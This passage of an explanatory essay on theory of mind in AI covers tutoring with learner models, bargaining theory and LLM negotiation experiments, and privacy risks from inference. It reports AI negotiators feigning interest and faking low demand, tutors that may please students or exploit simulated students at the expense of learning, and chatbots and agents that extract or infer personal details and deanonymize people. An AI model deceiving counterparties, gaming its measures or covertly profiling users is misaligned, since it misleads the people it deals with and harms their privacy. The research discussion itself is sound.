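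One conversation shows how a model of a student's beliefs can help a tutor. The task was to enclose a yard with 500 feet of fence, leaving a 10-foot gap for a gate. The participant wrote $x + 2y = 500$ and explained that he had removed a whole side because of the gate. The tutor asked whether the gate took up the entire side, and he corrected the equation to $2x + 2y - 10 = 500$. That question would not have helped someone who had made a different mistake. But the experiment included no conversations without this kind of diagnosis, so it can't show how much the diagnosis contributed.

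On a question like the one they had failed at the start, people's average score rose from 15% to 64%, and those who had only seen the right answers improved about as much as everyone else. So people can learn from a teacher who does not understand them, and the reply is too strong if it means that nobody can. The evidence better supports the weaker claim that a model of the learner sometimes helps, especially with beginners.

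AI tutors supervised by people have also had some success. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports an exploratory trial with 165 pupils in British secondary schools, in which human tutors checked every message from LearnLM, Google's tutoring model. Pupils taught this way were 5.5 percentage points more likely to solve a new kind of problem than pupils taught by human tutors alone. The trial compared whole tutoring systems, so it is not direct evidence about learner models.

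A tutor can't learn much about a student who hardly talks to it. Asher and colleagues cite a two-year trial of Khanmigo, Khan Academy's AI tutor, in which students used the tutor in only 17% of the sessions where they made mistakes. Most of their messages were clicks on suggested prompts or were one or two words long. Test scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year, compared with 0.32 for human tutoring in an earlier meta-analysis.

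### Teaching, pleasing and gaming the measure

Learners' satisfaction is a poor measure of how much they have learned. In Asher and colleagues' experiment, people who received explanations or guiding questions rated their feedback as more helpful than people who saw only the right answer, but the two groups combined did not score reliably higher. Street worries that a model able to predict how users will react may give them answers that please them now at the expense of their long-term goals. Students who know little about a subject are the least able to notice errors, and Street cites evidence that language models gave less accurate answers to users who seemed less knowledgeable.

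Developers can instead train a tutor using predictions of how students will respond. In *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues*, Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues (2025) generated several possible replies for each point in a conversation. A language model simulating the student estimated how likely each reply was to lead to a correct answer, and GPT-4o scored how well it followed good teaching practice. They then trained a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, to favor the higher-scoring replies. This resembles Bayesian teaching, except that a simulated student replaces the formula for the learner's beliefs.

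The second score matters because a tutor can get a correct answer from a student by simply telling the student the answer. Adak and colleagues warn that a tutor may learn shortcuts that work only on a simulated student, and teachers who have examined simulated students find them unrealistically attentive. If the same kind of model plays the student and judges the tutor, the judge may miss the faults that training introduced.

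### What protects a learner

A learner is best protected when the teacher gains only if the learner ends up believing the truth. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the human has no reason to mislead the robot, because a mistaken robot will serve her badly. A commercial tutor's interests may be less closely tied to its students'. If its developer earns more when students enjoy the lessons and keep subscribing, the tutor could use a good model of the student to make lessons more pleasant but no more effective.

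A learner can also test his conclusions. The pupil who believes the answer is "multiples of 4" should find a case where his two hypotheses give different answers, such as 6, and check it with a source that his teacher doesn't control. For a tutoring system, the equivalent is an exam like the one in Taipei, which students took without the chatbot and which outside graders marked.

Having several teachers helps if they choose their examples independently. If the rule is "even numbers" and a pupil believes it is "multiples of 4", a single example of 6 proves him wrong, however many 4s and 8s he has already seen. If three other people each show him a random even number, the chance that none of them proves him wrong is only 1 in 8. But three tutors built on the same language model may tend to choose the same examples, and would then be little better than one.

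Finally, the pupil might use examples only to rule out hypotheses. After seeing 4 he would still consider both rules equally likely, and after seeing 6 he would be sure of "even numbers". Nobody could mislead him with true examples. But if the rule were "multiples of 4", no number of true examples would convince him of it, and someone would have to tell him that 6 does not belong.

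## Bargaining: larger joint gains and a larger share for one side

A teacher who wants her pupil to learn can use what she knows about him only to help him. In a negotiation, knowing the other side can increase the joint gains, the total benefit an agreement creates over what the parties would have without it. It can also help one side with surplus extraction, taking a larger share of the joint gains without increasing them. Two small examples show how much of each effect to expect.

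### A seller who learns what the buyer would pay

Suppose a photographer wants to sell a magazine the right to print a picture she has already taken, so a sale costs her nothing. The most the magazine would pay is its reservation value, meaning the worst terms it would accept before walking away. She doesn't know this figure and thinks every value from 0 to 100 is equally likely. If she asks for a price $p$, the magazine buys with probability $1 - p/100$, so she can expect

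$$p\left(1 - \frac{p}{100}\right)$$

Her average revenue is highest when $p$ is 50, which brings her 25. The magazine then buys half the time and gains an average of 25 when it does, or 12.5 across all cases. The other half of the time, the picture is worth an average of 25 to the magazine but isn't printed, so an average of 12.5 across all cases is lost.

If she knew the most the magazine would pay, she would ask for just under that amount. The magazine would always buy, so the joint gains would rise from 37.5 to 50, and she would get all of them. Her own income would double from 25 to 50. Half of the increase would come from sales she would otherwise have lost, and the other half from the magazine's share.

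Partial knowledge has a different effect. The table shows the averages if she learns only which half or quarter of the range contains the magazine's value.

| What the photographer knows | Her gain | Magazine's gain | Wasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 25.0 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Which half | 31.3 | 15.6 | 3.1 |
| Which quarter | 39.1 | 10.2 | 0.8 |
| The exact value | 50.0 | 0 | 0 |

When she knows which half the value is in, she asks 25 in the lower half and 50 in the upper half. The magazine never pays more than before, and it can buy some pictures it would otherwise have gone without. When she knows which quarter the value is in, she asks 75 in the top quarter, and the magazine does worse on average than if she had known nothing. So a rough model of a buyer can help both sides, even if the seller uses it selfishly, but this depends on where the dividing line falls. If she learned only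 whether the value was above or below 75, the magazine's average gain would drop to 10.2.

### Two parties with different priorities

When two parties are negotiating only a price, knowledge of the other side can add value only by saving deals that would have failed. When there are several issues, it can also improve deals that would have happened anyway. Suppose two laboratories, A and B, have to divide a month's time on two machines, X and Y. All the time on X is worth 80 points to A and 20 to B, and all the time on Y is worth 20 points to A and 80 to B. Each laboratory could rent time elsewhere worth 30 points to it, so neither will accept less.

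Each side gets 40 + 10 = 50 if they split the time on each machine equally, but 80 if A takes all of X and B takes all of Y. Negotiators call this kind of trade logrolling, and it requires at least one side to know that their priorities differ. B will accept any offer worth at least 30, and A may find this out too. The table shows what A can do with each piece of knowledge, assuming A divides the time evenly unless it knows a reason not to.

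| | A doesn't know B's priorities | A knows B's priorities |
|---|---|---|
| **A doesn't know B would settle for 30** | 50 for A, 50 for B | 80 for A, 80 for B |
| **A knows B would settle for 30** | 70 for A, 30 for B | 92.5 for A, 30 for B |

In the lower right cell, A takes all of X and five eighths of Y. B gets three eighths of Y, which is worth exactly 30 to it. This outcome is Pareto-efficient, meaning that no other division would make one laboratory better off without making the other worse off. The outcome worth 80 to each laboratory is also Pareto-efficient, so a test of efficiency alone would give both the top score.

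But the total has fallen from 160 to 122.5, because each hour that A takes on Y is worth four times as much to B. If the laboratories could pay each other, and a point were worth the same amount of money to both, A would do better to let B have all of Y and charge B the money equivalent of 50 points. The total would stay at 160, with 130 for A and 30 for B. Without payments, surplus extraction can reduce the total value the parties create.

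### What to reveal and what to hide

In this example, B has good reason to tell A its priorities but hide its reservation value. B's result rises from 50 to 80 if A learns only B's priorities, but falls to 30 if A then learns that B would settle for 30.

Revealing priorities isn't completely safe either. Suppose B honestly says it values Y at 80 and X at 20, and the laboratories agree to divide the machines so that both get the same number of points. A falsely claims to value each machine at 50. The division that looks equal gives A all of X and 23% of Y, and each laboratory appears to get 61.5 points. In fact A gets 84.6. Lying has gained A only 4.6 points but has lost B 18.5. Meta's negotiating program from 2017 similarly feigned interest in items it didn't value.

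Sometimes a single fact, like the house seller's September deadline, is both a priority and a clue to a reservation value. He could ask for an early completion date without giving a reason, but a buyer with good theory of mind might still guess the reason.

### What private information costs

The waste in the photographer's case came partly from the order of play. If the magazine set a take-it-or-leave-it price, it would offer her almost nothing, and every sale would go ahead. Her ignorance would then not reduce the joint gains, but the magazine would get almost all of them.

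When both sides have private information, changing who makes the offer is no longer enough. In 1983 the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that no bargaining procedure can avoid the loss. They assumed that the buyer's value and the seller's cost are independent of each other, that each could lie anywhere in some range, and that the ranges overlap, so that a deal may or may not be worth making. If each party acts in its own interest, no procedure can then guarantee all of the following:

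- the parties trade whenever the buyer's value is higher than the seller's cost
- neither party expects to lose by taking part
- nobody outside has to add money

To see why, imagine an intermediary who asks the buyer for her true value and the seller for his true cost, and orders a sale whenever the value is higher. The buyer will understate her value if this lowers what she pays, and the seller will overstate his cost if this raises what he receives. The intermediary can remove both incentives to lie by charging the buyer the seller's cost and paying the seller the buyer's value. If the cost is 40 and the value is 70, the buyer pays 40, the seller receives 70, and the intermediary must cover the difference of 30, which equals the entire gain from the trade. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that any scheme will run a deficit on average if it always orders the right trades and neither side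 expects to lose by taking part.

The theorem doesn't say how large the loss must be. Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson, also in 1983, studied a simple procedure in which both sides write down a price at the same time. If the buyer's bid is at least as high as the seller's asking price, they trade halfway between the two. When the value $v$ and the cost $c$ are each equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, there is an equilibrium in which

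$$\text{bid} = \tfrac{2}{3}v + 8\tfrac{1}{3} \qquad \text{asking price} = \tfrac{2}{3}c + 25$$

A buyer with a value of 70 bids 55, and a seller with a cost of 40 asks for 51.7, so they trade. If the buyer's value is only 60, she bids 48.3 and they don't trade, although a trade would have produced a joint gain of 20.

In general they trade only if the value exceeds the cost by at least 25, so 44% of the worthwhile deals fail. But the failed deals are the least valuable ones, and the parties still realise about 84% of the possible gains, an average of 14.1 out of 16.7. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no procedure can do better in this case. The parties could do worse, because the same auction has other equilibria.

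In the double auction, each side gains about 7 on average. A seller who knew the buyer's value would charge her exactly that whenever it exceeded his cost, and would get all 16.7 of the possible gains. Of his extra 9.6, 2.6 would come from deals the auction misses and 7 from the buyer. If the buyer also knew the seller's cost, both would know whenever a deal was worth making, but they would still have to agree on a price.

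### When the parties are wrong about each other

All these losses occur even though everyone's beliefs are reasonable. Mistaken beliefs can prevent a deal altogether, as with the two countries that each thought they had an 80% chance of winning a war.

Suppose laboratory A thinks that B would probably settle for 30 but might have found a better offer and insist on 50. If A demands 92.5 and is wrong, the talks fail and A has to make do with its own alternative, worth 30. If it offers B 50, it gets 87.5 for certain. Let $q$ be the probability that B would settle for 30. The greedy demand is better for A only if

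$$92.5q + 30(1-q) > 87.5$$

which is true when $q$ is above 0.92. An overconfident A would therefore risk losing 57.5 points to gain 5. An A that is only 80% sure would offer 50, even to a B that would have taken 30. So a little doubt about the other side's reservation value can protect that side from exploitation, and a better model of it can remove the protection.

A threat can fail because of a second-order mistake, in which the threatener is wrong about what the target believes. Suppose someone demands 30 from a target and threatens damage that would cost the target 100 and also hurt the threatener. The target should pay if it thinks there is more than a 30% chance that the threat is a binding commitment. Say the target puts the chance at 20%, but the threatener believes the target puts it at 50%. The threatener makes the commitment, expecting to be paid, but the target refuses and both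 suffer. A threatener who knew what the target really believed would have had no reason to make the threat. But if the target really had put the chance at 50%, a threatener who knew this would have known that the threat would work.

### Colored Trails

The examples so far assume that one side knows something about the other. In *Negotiating with other minds* (2015), de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij simulated agents that had to infer such things from each other's offers. The agents played Colored Trails, a board game that researchers use to study negotiation. Two players start in the middle of a board of 25 coloured tiles. Each has four coloured chips and a goal that the other can't see. To move onto a tile, a player must hand in a chip of the same colour. A player gets 100 points for each step towards the goal, 500 more for reaching it, and 50 for each unused chip. The players take turns proposing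 exchanges of chips until one accepts or gives up, and both lose 1 point per round.

In one example, a player is one white chip short of his goal and has two grey chips left over. His partner has three white chips. If the player trades both grey chips for one white chip, his score rises from 300 to 800, and the trade may also benefit his partner. But a partner who knows how badly he needs the white chip could ask for more.

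The agents differed in their order of theory of mind. A zero-order agent tracks how often others accept each kind of offer. If they accepted 220 of 250 offers of two chips for one, it expects a similar offer to succeed 88% of the time. A first-order agent considers what it would accept in its partner's place, and uses the partner's offers to infer the partner's goal. A second-order agent also considers what its own offers reveal. In one situation, it can choose between an offer that would let its partner rule out five of its possible goals and one that would rule out only two, depending on whether it wants its partner to know what it needs.

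| Agents | Who gets more | Joint gains |
|---|---|---|
| Both zero-order | Whoever adjusts more slowly, unless both refuse to adjust | Over 400 points at best, nothing if neither adjusts |
| Zero-order and first-order | The zero-order agent | No higher than the best for two zero-order agents |
| First-order and second-order | Usually the second-order agent | Depend mostly on how fast the first-order agent adjusts |
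| Both second-order | About equal | Below the best for two zero-order agents |

The first row is a bargaining version of Chicken in which two stubborn agents repeat the same offers until the game stops. A first-order agent prevents this by making offers its partner can accept, but the partner gets most of the benefit.

The researchers had expected joint gains to rise with either agent's order of theory of mind, but they found no evidence that theory of mind directly increased them. It did make cooperation more stable. When two second-order agents negotiated, the speed of adjustment that was best for each was also best for their combined score, so neither could gain by being more stubborn. This happened even though neither agent placed any value on the other's score. However, the agents also wasted some rounds on offers meant only to provoke a useful counteroffer.

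In a separate experiment, 27 students each played 24 games against these agents. They scored 60 points more than zero-order agents and 50 points less than first-order agents, so first-order theory of mind gave an advantage over people that it had not given over simple programs. Students and second-order agents did about equally well, and their deals tended to be closer to Pareto-efficient, though with so few students the differences in efficiency are only suggestive. Students made more offers typical of second-order reasoning when they played second-order agents, although nobody had told them that their opponents reasoned differently.

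A later version of the game gave a more favourable result. In *Higher-order theory of mind is especially useful in unpredictable negotiations* (2022), de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij had two agents compete to trade with a third, the responder, who accepted the better of their two offers or neither. All three agents could see one another's goals, and the two competitors each made only one offer per game. Reaching a goal was worth 50 points in this version, so the scores are not comparable with the earlier ones.

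When the same board and goals came up every time, two zero-order proposers gained about 15 points each and the responder gained 21.4. When both proposers had second-order theory of mind, they gained 14.4 each and the responder gained 28.1. The joint gains rose from about 51 points to 57, and the responder got more than the whole increase. Second-order proposers made better offers only if they thought their rival could also reason about others, so generosity doesn't explain those offers. Third-order theory of mind helped only the agent that had it, and fourth-order theory of mind gave no further benefit.

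Theory of mind mattered most when every game had a new board. In those games, zero-order proposers couldn't learn from experience, kept asking for all the chips, and gained nothing. A first-order proposer facing a zero-order rival gained 22 points on average.

In both papers, agents could increase the joint gains by understanding what others wanted, but the size of the increase depended on the setting. Agents that can exchange many offers on the same board can learn what works without theory of mind. De Weerd and colleagues think this partly explains why theory of mind helped less in the two-player game. Competition also seems to have protected the responder, because a proposer that understood her well could not exploit her while an equally capable rival was ready to offer more.

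### Value created and value claimed by language models

Language models have negotiated with each other in large experiments that measured value created and value claimed separately. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) invited 253 people to write instructions for a negotiating agent. Every agent ran on GPT-4o mini and negotiated with every other agent, for about 120,000 negotiations in all. In one task they negotiated the price of a chair. The other two tasks, between a landlord and tenant and between a recruiter and job candidate, involved several issues, so the agents could create value by logrolling.

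GPT-4.5 scored each set of instructions for warmth, which included showing empathy and understanding the other side's needs. In the tasks with several issues, warmer agents created more value and earned more for themselves, mainly because they reached more deals. Among negotiations that ended in a deal, warmer agents earned less than colder ones, and warmth had no significant effect on the value created.

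For example, an agent that closes 90% of its deals and earns 50 points from each averages 45 points per negotiation. One that earns 60 points from each deal but closes only 70% averages 42. Anyone who looked only at completed deals would prefer the second agent, although it does worse overall and leaves more of its partners with nothing.

The experiment does not show that warm agents understood others better. The scores measured what people asked for in their instructions, and people who asked for warmth may also have written better instructions in other ways.

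*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) reports 9,840 negotiations between language models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. In each, a seller and a buyer had to agree on a quantity of goods and a total payment. Only the buyer knew whether demand for the goods was high or low. Both sides knew everything else, including how much each would lose by waiting.

In the main experiment, where each model negotiated with a copy of itself, the agents reached a deal 98.9% of the time and realised 95.4% of the possible gains. The companies' strongest models realised 98.9% of the gains and their weakest 91.0%. But the models took about three rounds to agree, whereas ideal bargainers would have needed 1.25. If we count the researchers' penalty for delay, the models lost about a third of the possible gains. A round between programs takes only seconds, so this loss would usually be smaller in practice.

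Buyers got an average of 40% of the gains with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen models. Liang and Xu also compared the effects of the buyer's demand, who made the first offer, how patient each side was, and the strength of the model. Together, these factors explained only 7% of the variation in value created and 15% of the variation in the buyer's share, so most of the differences between individual negotiations had other causes. Of the explained variation in value created, the strength of the model accounted for 66% and patience for 7%. Of the explained variation in the buyer's share, the strength of the model accounted for only 8% and patience for 90%.

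Buyers with high demand had a reason to hide it, like the shopper in the fruit game. A buyer with low demand wants the seller to know it but may not be believed. When the researchers classified the models' reasoning, high-demand buyers tried to pass for low-demand ones in about 14% of turns on average, while low-demand buyers almost never pretended to have high demand. Low-demand buyers tried to signal their true demand in about 65% of turns, compared with 22% for high-demand buyers. High-demand buyers also ordered 7.1% less than the best quantity. Private information may have caused part of this shortfall, but the researchers note that the quantities alone don't prove that buyers were pretending.

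When the other side's impatience was known, the models exploited it, but much less than ideal bargainers would have. When the seller was patient and the buyer was not, theory predicted that the buyer would get about 13% of the gains, but buyers got 40%. When the buyer was the patient one, theory predicted 91% and buyers got 71%. Neither experiment varied how well the models understood each other while keeping everything else the same, so they don't show how a better understanding of the other side would change these shares.

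### What a fair division would be

The models' results were closer to an even split than theory predicted, but an even split isn't always fair. Suppose laboratory A gets a better outside offer, worth 60 points, while B's alternative is still worth 30. Dividing each machine's time equally would give A only 50, so A would refuse.

One standard is to give both sides equal gains over what they would have without a deal. A then takes all of X and 30% of Y. It gets 86 and B gets 56, so each is 26 better off than without a deal. Another is the solution that the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950, which maximises the product of the two gains:

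$$(u_A - d_A)(u_B - d_B)$$

Here $u$ is what a party gets from the deal and $d$ is what it would get without one. The Nash solution gives each laboratory 80, a gain of 20 for A and 50 for B. The product of these gains is 1,000, compared with 676 if the gains are equal.

There is a case for each solution. Equal gains are easy to explain, but here they reduce the total by 18 points. They also require a point to mean the same thing to both laboratories. If A started counting each of its points as two, the rule of equal gains would give it 81.7 of its original points instead of 86, while the Nash solution would stay the same. Under the Nash solution, however, B might wonder why A's better alternative should give A no advantage at all in this case, or A might object that B gains more than twice as much.

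Agents that follow different standards of fairness may fail to agree. If one developer trains A's agent to insist on equal gains and another trains B's agent to insist on the Nash solution, A's agent will demand 86 and B's will offer 80. The developers could prevent this by choosing a common standard before their agents negotiate.

Whichever standard they choose, they need to know how much each laboratory values each machine and what each laboratory could get elsewhere. Both laboratories have reason to misreport these figures. If A claims that its outside offer is worth 70 instead of 60, equal gains would give A 88 and B 48, while the Nash solution would give A 81.25 and B 75.

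An agent with good theory of mind might be able to estimate the true figures and propose a fair division without relying on what A says. But an agent working for A could use the same estimates to see that B would accept 30. The laboratories could instead give their figures to a neutral program that told them only the result. A could then not use B's reservation value against B, but it could still lie about its own.

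## Asking other agents compared with inferring what they do not say

A neutral program that divides machine time between two laboratories has to find out what each values. It could ask them, although they may lie, or it could study their past bookings without telling them. The first is overt communication, in which an agent chooses what to reveal, and the second is covert inference, in which someone learns about an agent from its behaviour or words without its knowledge or intention.

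Both overt communication and inference can involve words or actions. A woman who makes one paperclip and one staple to show a robot what she likes is communicating overtly. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) describe a woman who asks a chatbot to help her write an email requesting sick leave. The chatbot can infer her role at work, how she gets on with her manager and something about her health, none of which she has stated.

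Dafoe and colleagues suggest that asking may be safer to improve than inferring. They think skill at cheap talk (non-binding messages that the sender gives up nothing to send) plausibly favours cooperation over coercion, because an agent can ignore a channel that does it more harm than good. It is harder for an agent to avoid being observed. The shopper, for example, could hide her taste for oranges only by eating an apple she hardly liked. If they are right, developers could improve how AI systems ask and answer questions, and be more careful about improving how the systems infer what people don't say.

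### What free messages can convey

Talk works best when agents' interests agree. In the Stag Hunt, a hunter who truthfully says "stag" gains if the other believes it. A hunter who secretly plans to hunt hares gets 0 whatever the other does, so has nothing to gain by lying. In Chicken, each driver wants the other to believe "I am going straight" whether or not it is true, so neither has much reason to believe the other's claim.

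*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyzes what happens between these extremes. Suppose a manager must decide how many hours of computer time to give his engineer for her project. She knows how many it needs, but he thinks every number from 0 to 100 is equally likely. He wants to give exactly what the project needs, while she wants 10 hours more. If he believed any figure she gave, she would add 10. If he subtracted 10 to correct for this, she would add 20, so he can't rely on any exact figure she gives.

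A vague message can. Suppose she says only "small" or "large", and he responds with the middle of the range that each word covers. Let $a$ be the dividing line. An engineer who needs exactly $a$ hours wants $a + 10$, and she must find the two responses equally good:

$$a + 10 = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{a}{2} + \frac{a + 100}{2}\right)$$

This gives $a = 30$, so "small" gets her 15 hours and "large" gets her 65. If she needs 20, she wants 30, which is closer to 15 than to 65, so she honestly says "small". The table shows the most informative messages that stay believable as her interests move away from his.

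| Extra hours she wants | What she can credibly tell him | His average error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The exact number | 0 |
| 2 | 0–4, 4–16, 16–36, 36–64 or 64–100 | 6.6 hours |
| 10 | 0–30 or 30–100 | 14.5 hours |
| 25 or more | Nothing | 25 hours |

Vagueness is bad for her too. When she wants 10 extra hours, the two messages leave her an average of 16.5 hours away from what she would like. If she could bind herself to tell the exact truth, she would always be just 10 hours short.

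Covert inference would have the same effect. If the manager could work out the project's exact need from its logs, he would make no errors, and she would be better off on average, though not every time. When the project needs 55 hours, she says "large" and gets 65, exactly what she wants, but she would get only 55 if he used the logs. The example also depends on the manager wanting to give the project what it needs, whereas the photographer who learned exactly what the magazine would pay used that knowledge to take all of the magazine's gains.

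### Proof, and what silence reveals

An agent whose word is not trusted may still be able to show that it is telling the truth. One way is to send a costly signal, an action that would not be worth taking if the claim were false. Dafoe and colleagues give the standard example of a good grade in an arduous course. Suppose an employer will pay 10,000 more for a certain aptitude, and the course takes effort equivalent to 4,000 for people who have it and 15,000 for everyone else. Only people with the aptitude gain by taking the course, so the employer can trust the grade. But if the course teaches nothing useful, their effort is wasted compared with a situation in which the employer could simply trust what they said.

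Showing evidence that others can check is often an easier way for an agent to be believed. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with verifiable disclosure, in which agents can withhold information but can't lie. Suppose five people are selling cars worth 2,000, 4,000, 6,000, 8,000 and 10,000, and each has an inspection certificate that nobody can forge. If they all hide their certificates, buyers pay the average, 6,000. The owner of the best car therefore shows his and gets 10,000. The other four cars are worth an average of 5,000, so the owner of the 8,000 car shows hers. The average of the remaining cars falls to 4,000, so the owner of the 6,000 car does the same, and then to 3,000, so the owner of the 4,000 car does too. Only the owner of the worst car has no reason to show a certificate, so buyers can infer that his car is worth 2,000.

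Economists call this unravelling. It can make everyone's information available without lies or covert inference, but it also weakens the protection people get from choosing what to reveal. If an insurer offers a discount to customers who share their step counts, it may assume that those who refuse hardly walk.

Unravelling can stop early. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) reviews two common reasons: others may not know whether a silent party has any proof to show, and showing proof may be costly. If showing a certificate cost 1,500, the owner of the 4,000 car would be left with 2,500. He would get 3,000 by staying silent along with the owner of the worst car.

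*From Design to Disclosure* (2024) studies cases in which the other side would use full knowledge to take everything it could, and finds that being able to disclose evidence may also leave a party worse off than having none. This can happen to the magazine buying the photographer's picture. When it could not prove what the picture was worth to it, it gained 12.5 on average. Suppose it can now prove this, and the photographer takes silence to mean that the picture is worth 100. She asks for 100 if the magazine stays silent and for the exact value if the magazine proves it, so the magazine gains nothing either way. In a better equilibrium, the magazine proves only which half of the range its value is in and gains 15.6 on average, but nothing guarantees that the two sides will reach it.

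### Disclosing only to someone who is bound

DiGiovanni and Clifton give an example in which the same fear causes a war. One country offers another a share of a disputed territory without knowing how strong the other's army is. If it thinks the army is probably weak, it offers little, and a strong opponent will refuse and fight. The second country could let inspectors in to see its strength, but they would also see which of two sites is its weak point. Suppose the first country gains 10 from a surprise attack on the weak site and loses 20 from an attack on the other. While it has to guess, it would lose 5 on average by attacking, so it doesn't attack. After an inspection, it would be certain to gain 10. The second country therefore keeps the inspectors out, and if its army is strong, the two countries fight a war that proof of its strength could have prevented.

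Their solution, conditional disclosure, applies program equilibrium to secrets. Each side hands its decisions to a device that follows a rule such as "if the other device has this same rule, disclose everything and carry out the agreed settlement; otherwise, disclose nothing and punish the other side." The second country then reveals its weak point only to an opponent that has bound itself not to attack it. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that such devices can support any feasible outcome that gives each party at least what it could expect if the others punished it. These include efficient outcomes, even in the kind of bargaining where Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that ordinary procedures must miss some worthwhile deals.

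Because two peaceful devices may not be identical, DiGiovanni and Clifton also designed programs that simulate each other and cooperate if the other would. To stop each program from simulating the other forever, they gave it a small probability $\varepsilon$ of cooperating without checking, and used a shared random signal so that all the programs do this at the same time. A cheat can exploit this, but can gain no more than

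$$u\left(\frac{1}{(1-\varepsilon)^2} - 1\right)$$

where $u$ is the highest payoff anyone can get in the game. If $\varepsilon$ is 1%, the limit is about 2% of $u$.

Each side also has to prove which code it will run without exposing the secrets stored in that code. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest putting copies of the agents in a sealed box, where they can inspect each other but report only what both devices allow. They acknowledged in 2023 that no AI system or human institution was transparent enough for this. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) objects that revealing strategies or source code may be impractical.

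### Whether listeners can protect themselves by ignoring talk

In Crawford and Sobel's model, the manager never does worse on average by listening, because he knows how much the engineer wants to exaggerate. The suggestion by Dafoe and colleagues requires this kind of listener. Suppose instead that she wants 40 extra hours and he believes whatever figure she gives. She adds 40 to the true number, up to the maximum of 100, and he gives her an average of 32 hours too many. If he had ignored her and always given 50, his average error would have been 25. But he has no reason to ignore her as long as he thinks she is honest.

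To know when to ignore someone, a listener has to judge what the speaker wants, which is first-order theory of mind. So improving how AI systems talk without improving how people or other systems interpret them could leave listeners worse off. In the persuasion experiments with language models, more persuasive methods produced less accurate claims, which is consistent with this.

The speaker can also influence whether a conversation seems worth continuing. In a user study in *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (2025), chatbots tried to collect personal details in several ways. With some of the chatbots, people protected themselves by giving vague answers, such as an age range or "a small city", or details they openly said were made up. People could leave at any time, but many enjoyed talking to an empathetic version. It seemed almost as benign as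 an ordinary chatbot but collected significantly more personal information.

*Power of Words* (2025) gives some evidence about how much it helps a chatbot to understand the person it is questioning. The baseline obtained the information it sought about 33% of the time, compared with 56.8% for a chatbot that switched between strategies at random and 73.3% for one that adapted its strategy to the user. The paper attributes the advantage of adapting to the chatbot's ability to estimate users' intentions, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of that ability. On average, people revealed about one of the details that the adaptive chatbot wanted and two others that it had not targeted.

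Better questioning therefore also makes covert inference easier. Nguyen cites work in which inferences about a user became more accurate as a conversation went on. In another example, Anthropic had an AI system interview 125 scientists, who had agreed to answer questions about how they used AI in their work. Anthropic removed some identifying details and published the transcripts. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, had an AI agent with web search try to identify 33 of the scientists from their answers, all of whom had talked about their past research. The agent named 11, and the researchers judged nine of these to be right, although they could not fully verify them.

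### What can be inferred from ordinary text and pictures

In 2024 Staab and colleagues showed that language models could infer personal details such as location, income and sex from people's Reddit posts. The best model's first guess was right up to 85% of the time, and one of its first three guesses up to 95% of the time, at about a hundredth of the cost of human investigators. *Private Attribute Inference from Images with Vision-Language Models* (Tömekçe et al., 2024) reported up to 77.6% accuracy on photographs in which the clues did not come from people's appearance. Models that were better in general were also better at this, so developers may improve covert inference without trying to.

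Lermen and colleagues tried to identify people by name, rather than only guess details about them. They collected the posts of 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles. They summarised each user's posts, removed direct identifiers, and gave the result to an agent that could search the web. The agent correctly identified 226 people (67%), named the wrong person in 25 cases, and gave no answer in most of the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

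These people were easier to find than most because they had not been trying to hide. In a harder test, the researchers tried to match accounts belonging to the same person across different Reddit film communities. When they tuned the method so that 99% of the matches it named were correct, it found only 2.8% of the true matches. Lermen and colleagues think the main change is that identifying someone now takes less effort. A skilled investigator could notice the same clues, but would rarely spend hours on an ordinary person.

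These results show that people reveal more than they mean to, but they provide little evidence about theory of mind, because names and ages are not beliefs or intentions. There also seems to be little research on the problem. *Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* (2025) found that only 5.8% of published work on privacy and language models was about inferring personal details indirectly.

People are also bad at preventing such inferences. *Beyond PII* (Wang, Taft and colleagues, 2025) showed 240 Americans short texts that each gave away one personal detail, such as the writer's occupation or age. Participants were only slightly better than chance at recognising which detail a text revealed. Once told what it was, they tried to rewrite the text to hide it, and succeeded in 28% of cases. Most people paraphrased, which was the least effective method because the clue usually survives in different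 words. Making the text more general or more ambiguous worked better, as did asking ChatGPT to rewrite it. The texts were synthetic, so people might do better with their own writing, where they know what they want to hide. The study still supports the claim that covert inference is hard to avoid, even for someone who knows exactly what to conceal.

### When an agent speaks for someone else

A person who uses an AI agent to negotiate or book appointments has to trust it with information that others could use. An agent making a dental appointment may need to share its user's insurance number, but not that he is getting divorced. One theory of privacy, contextual integrity, holds that whether information is appropriate to share depends on the context, including what the information is, who receives it and on what terms. Monteiro and colleagues cite evidence that language models systematically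 fail to apply this idea unaided, but do better when they have to reason through each factor.

Researchers have begun to test agents for such leaks, and *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026) cites benchmarks that cover web agents, the information models keep in memory, and whether models respect privacy norms when they act. Tests of what an agent says may still miss what others can infer from its behaviour. A house seller's agent could keep the September deadline secret and still give it away by answering every offer within a minute and lowering the price each week. To avoid this, the agent must consider what the other side will infer from its actions, which is second-order theory of mind. In this case, a developer who weakened the agent's model of other minds would make its user's secrets less safe.

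### When asking is not enough

Sometimes there is no time to ask, as when a pedestrian walks towards the road in front of a self-driving car. In other cases people don't know the answer. Dafoe and colleagues point out that people may lack conscious access to their own preferences, and probably could not fully state their preferences about broad subjects. For example, a man may sincerely say he wants to read more serious books but enjoy only thrillers.

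When asking is possible, it takes up the other person's time. A simple rule is to ask a clarifying question when

$$(1 - p)\,L > c$$

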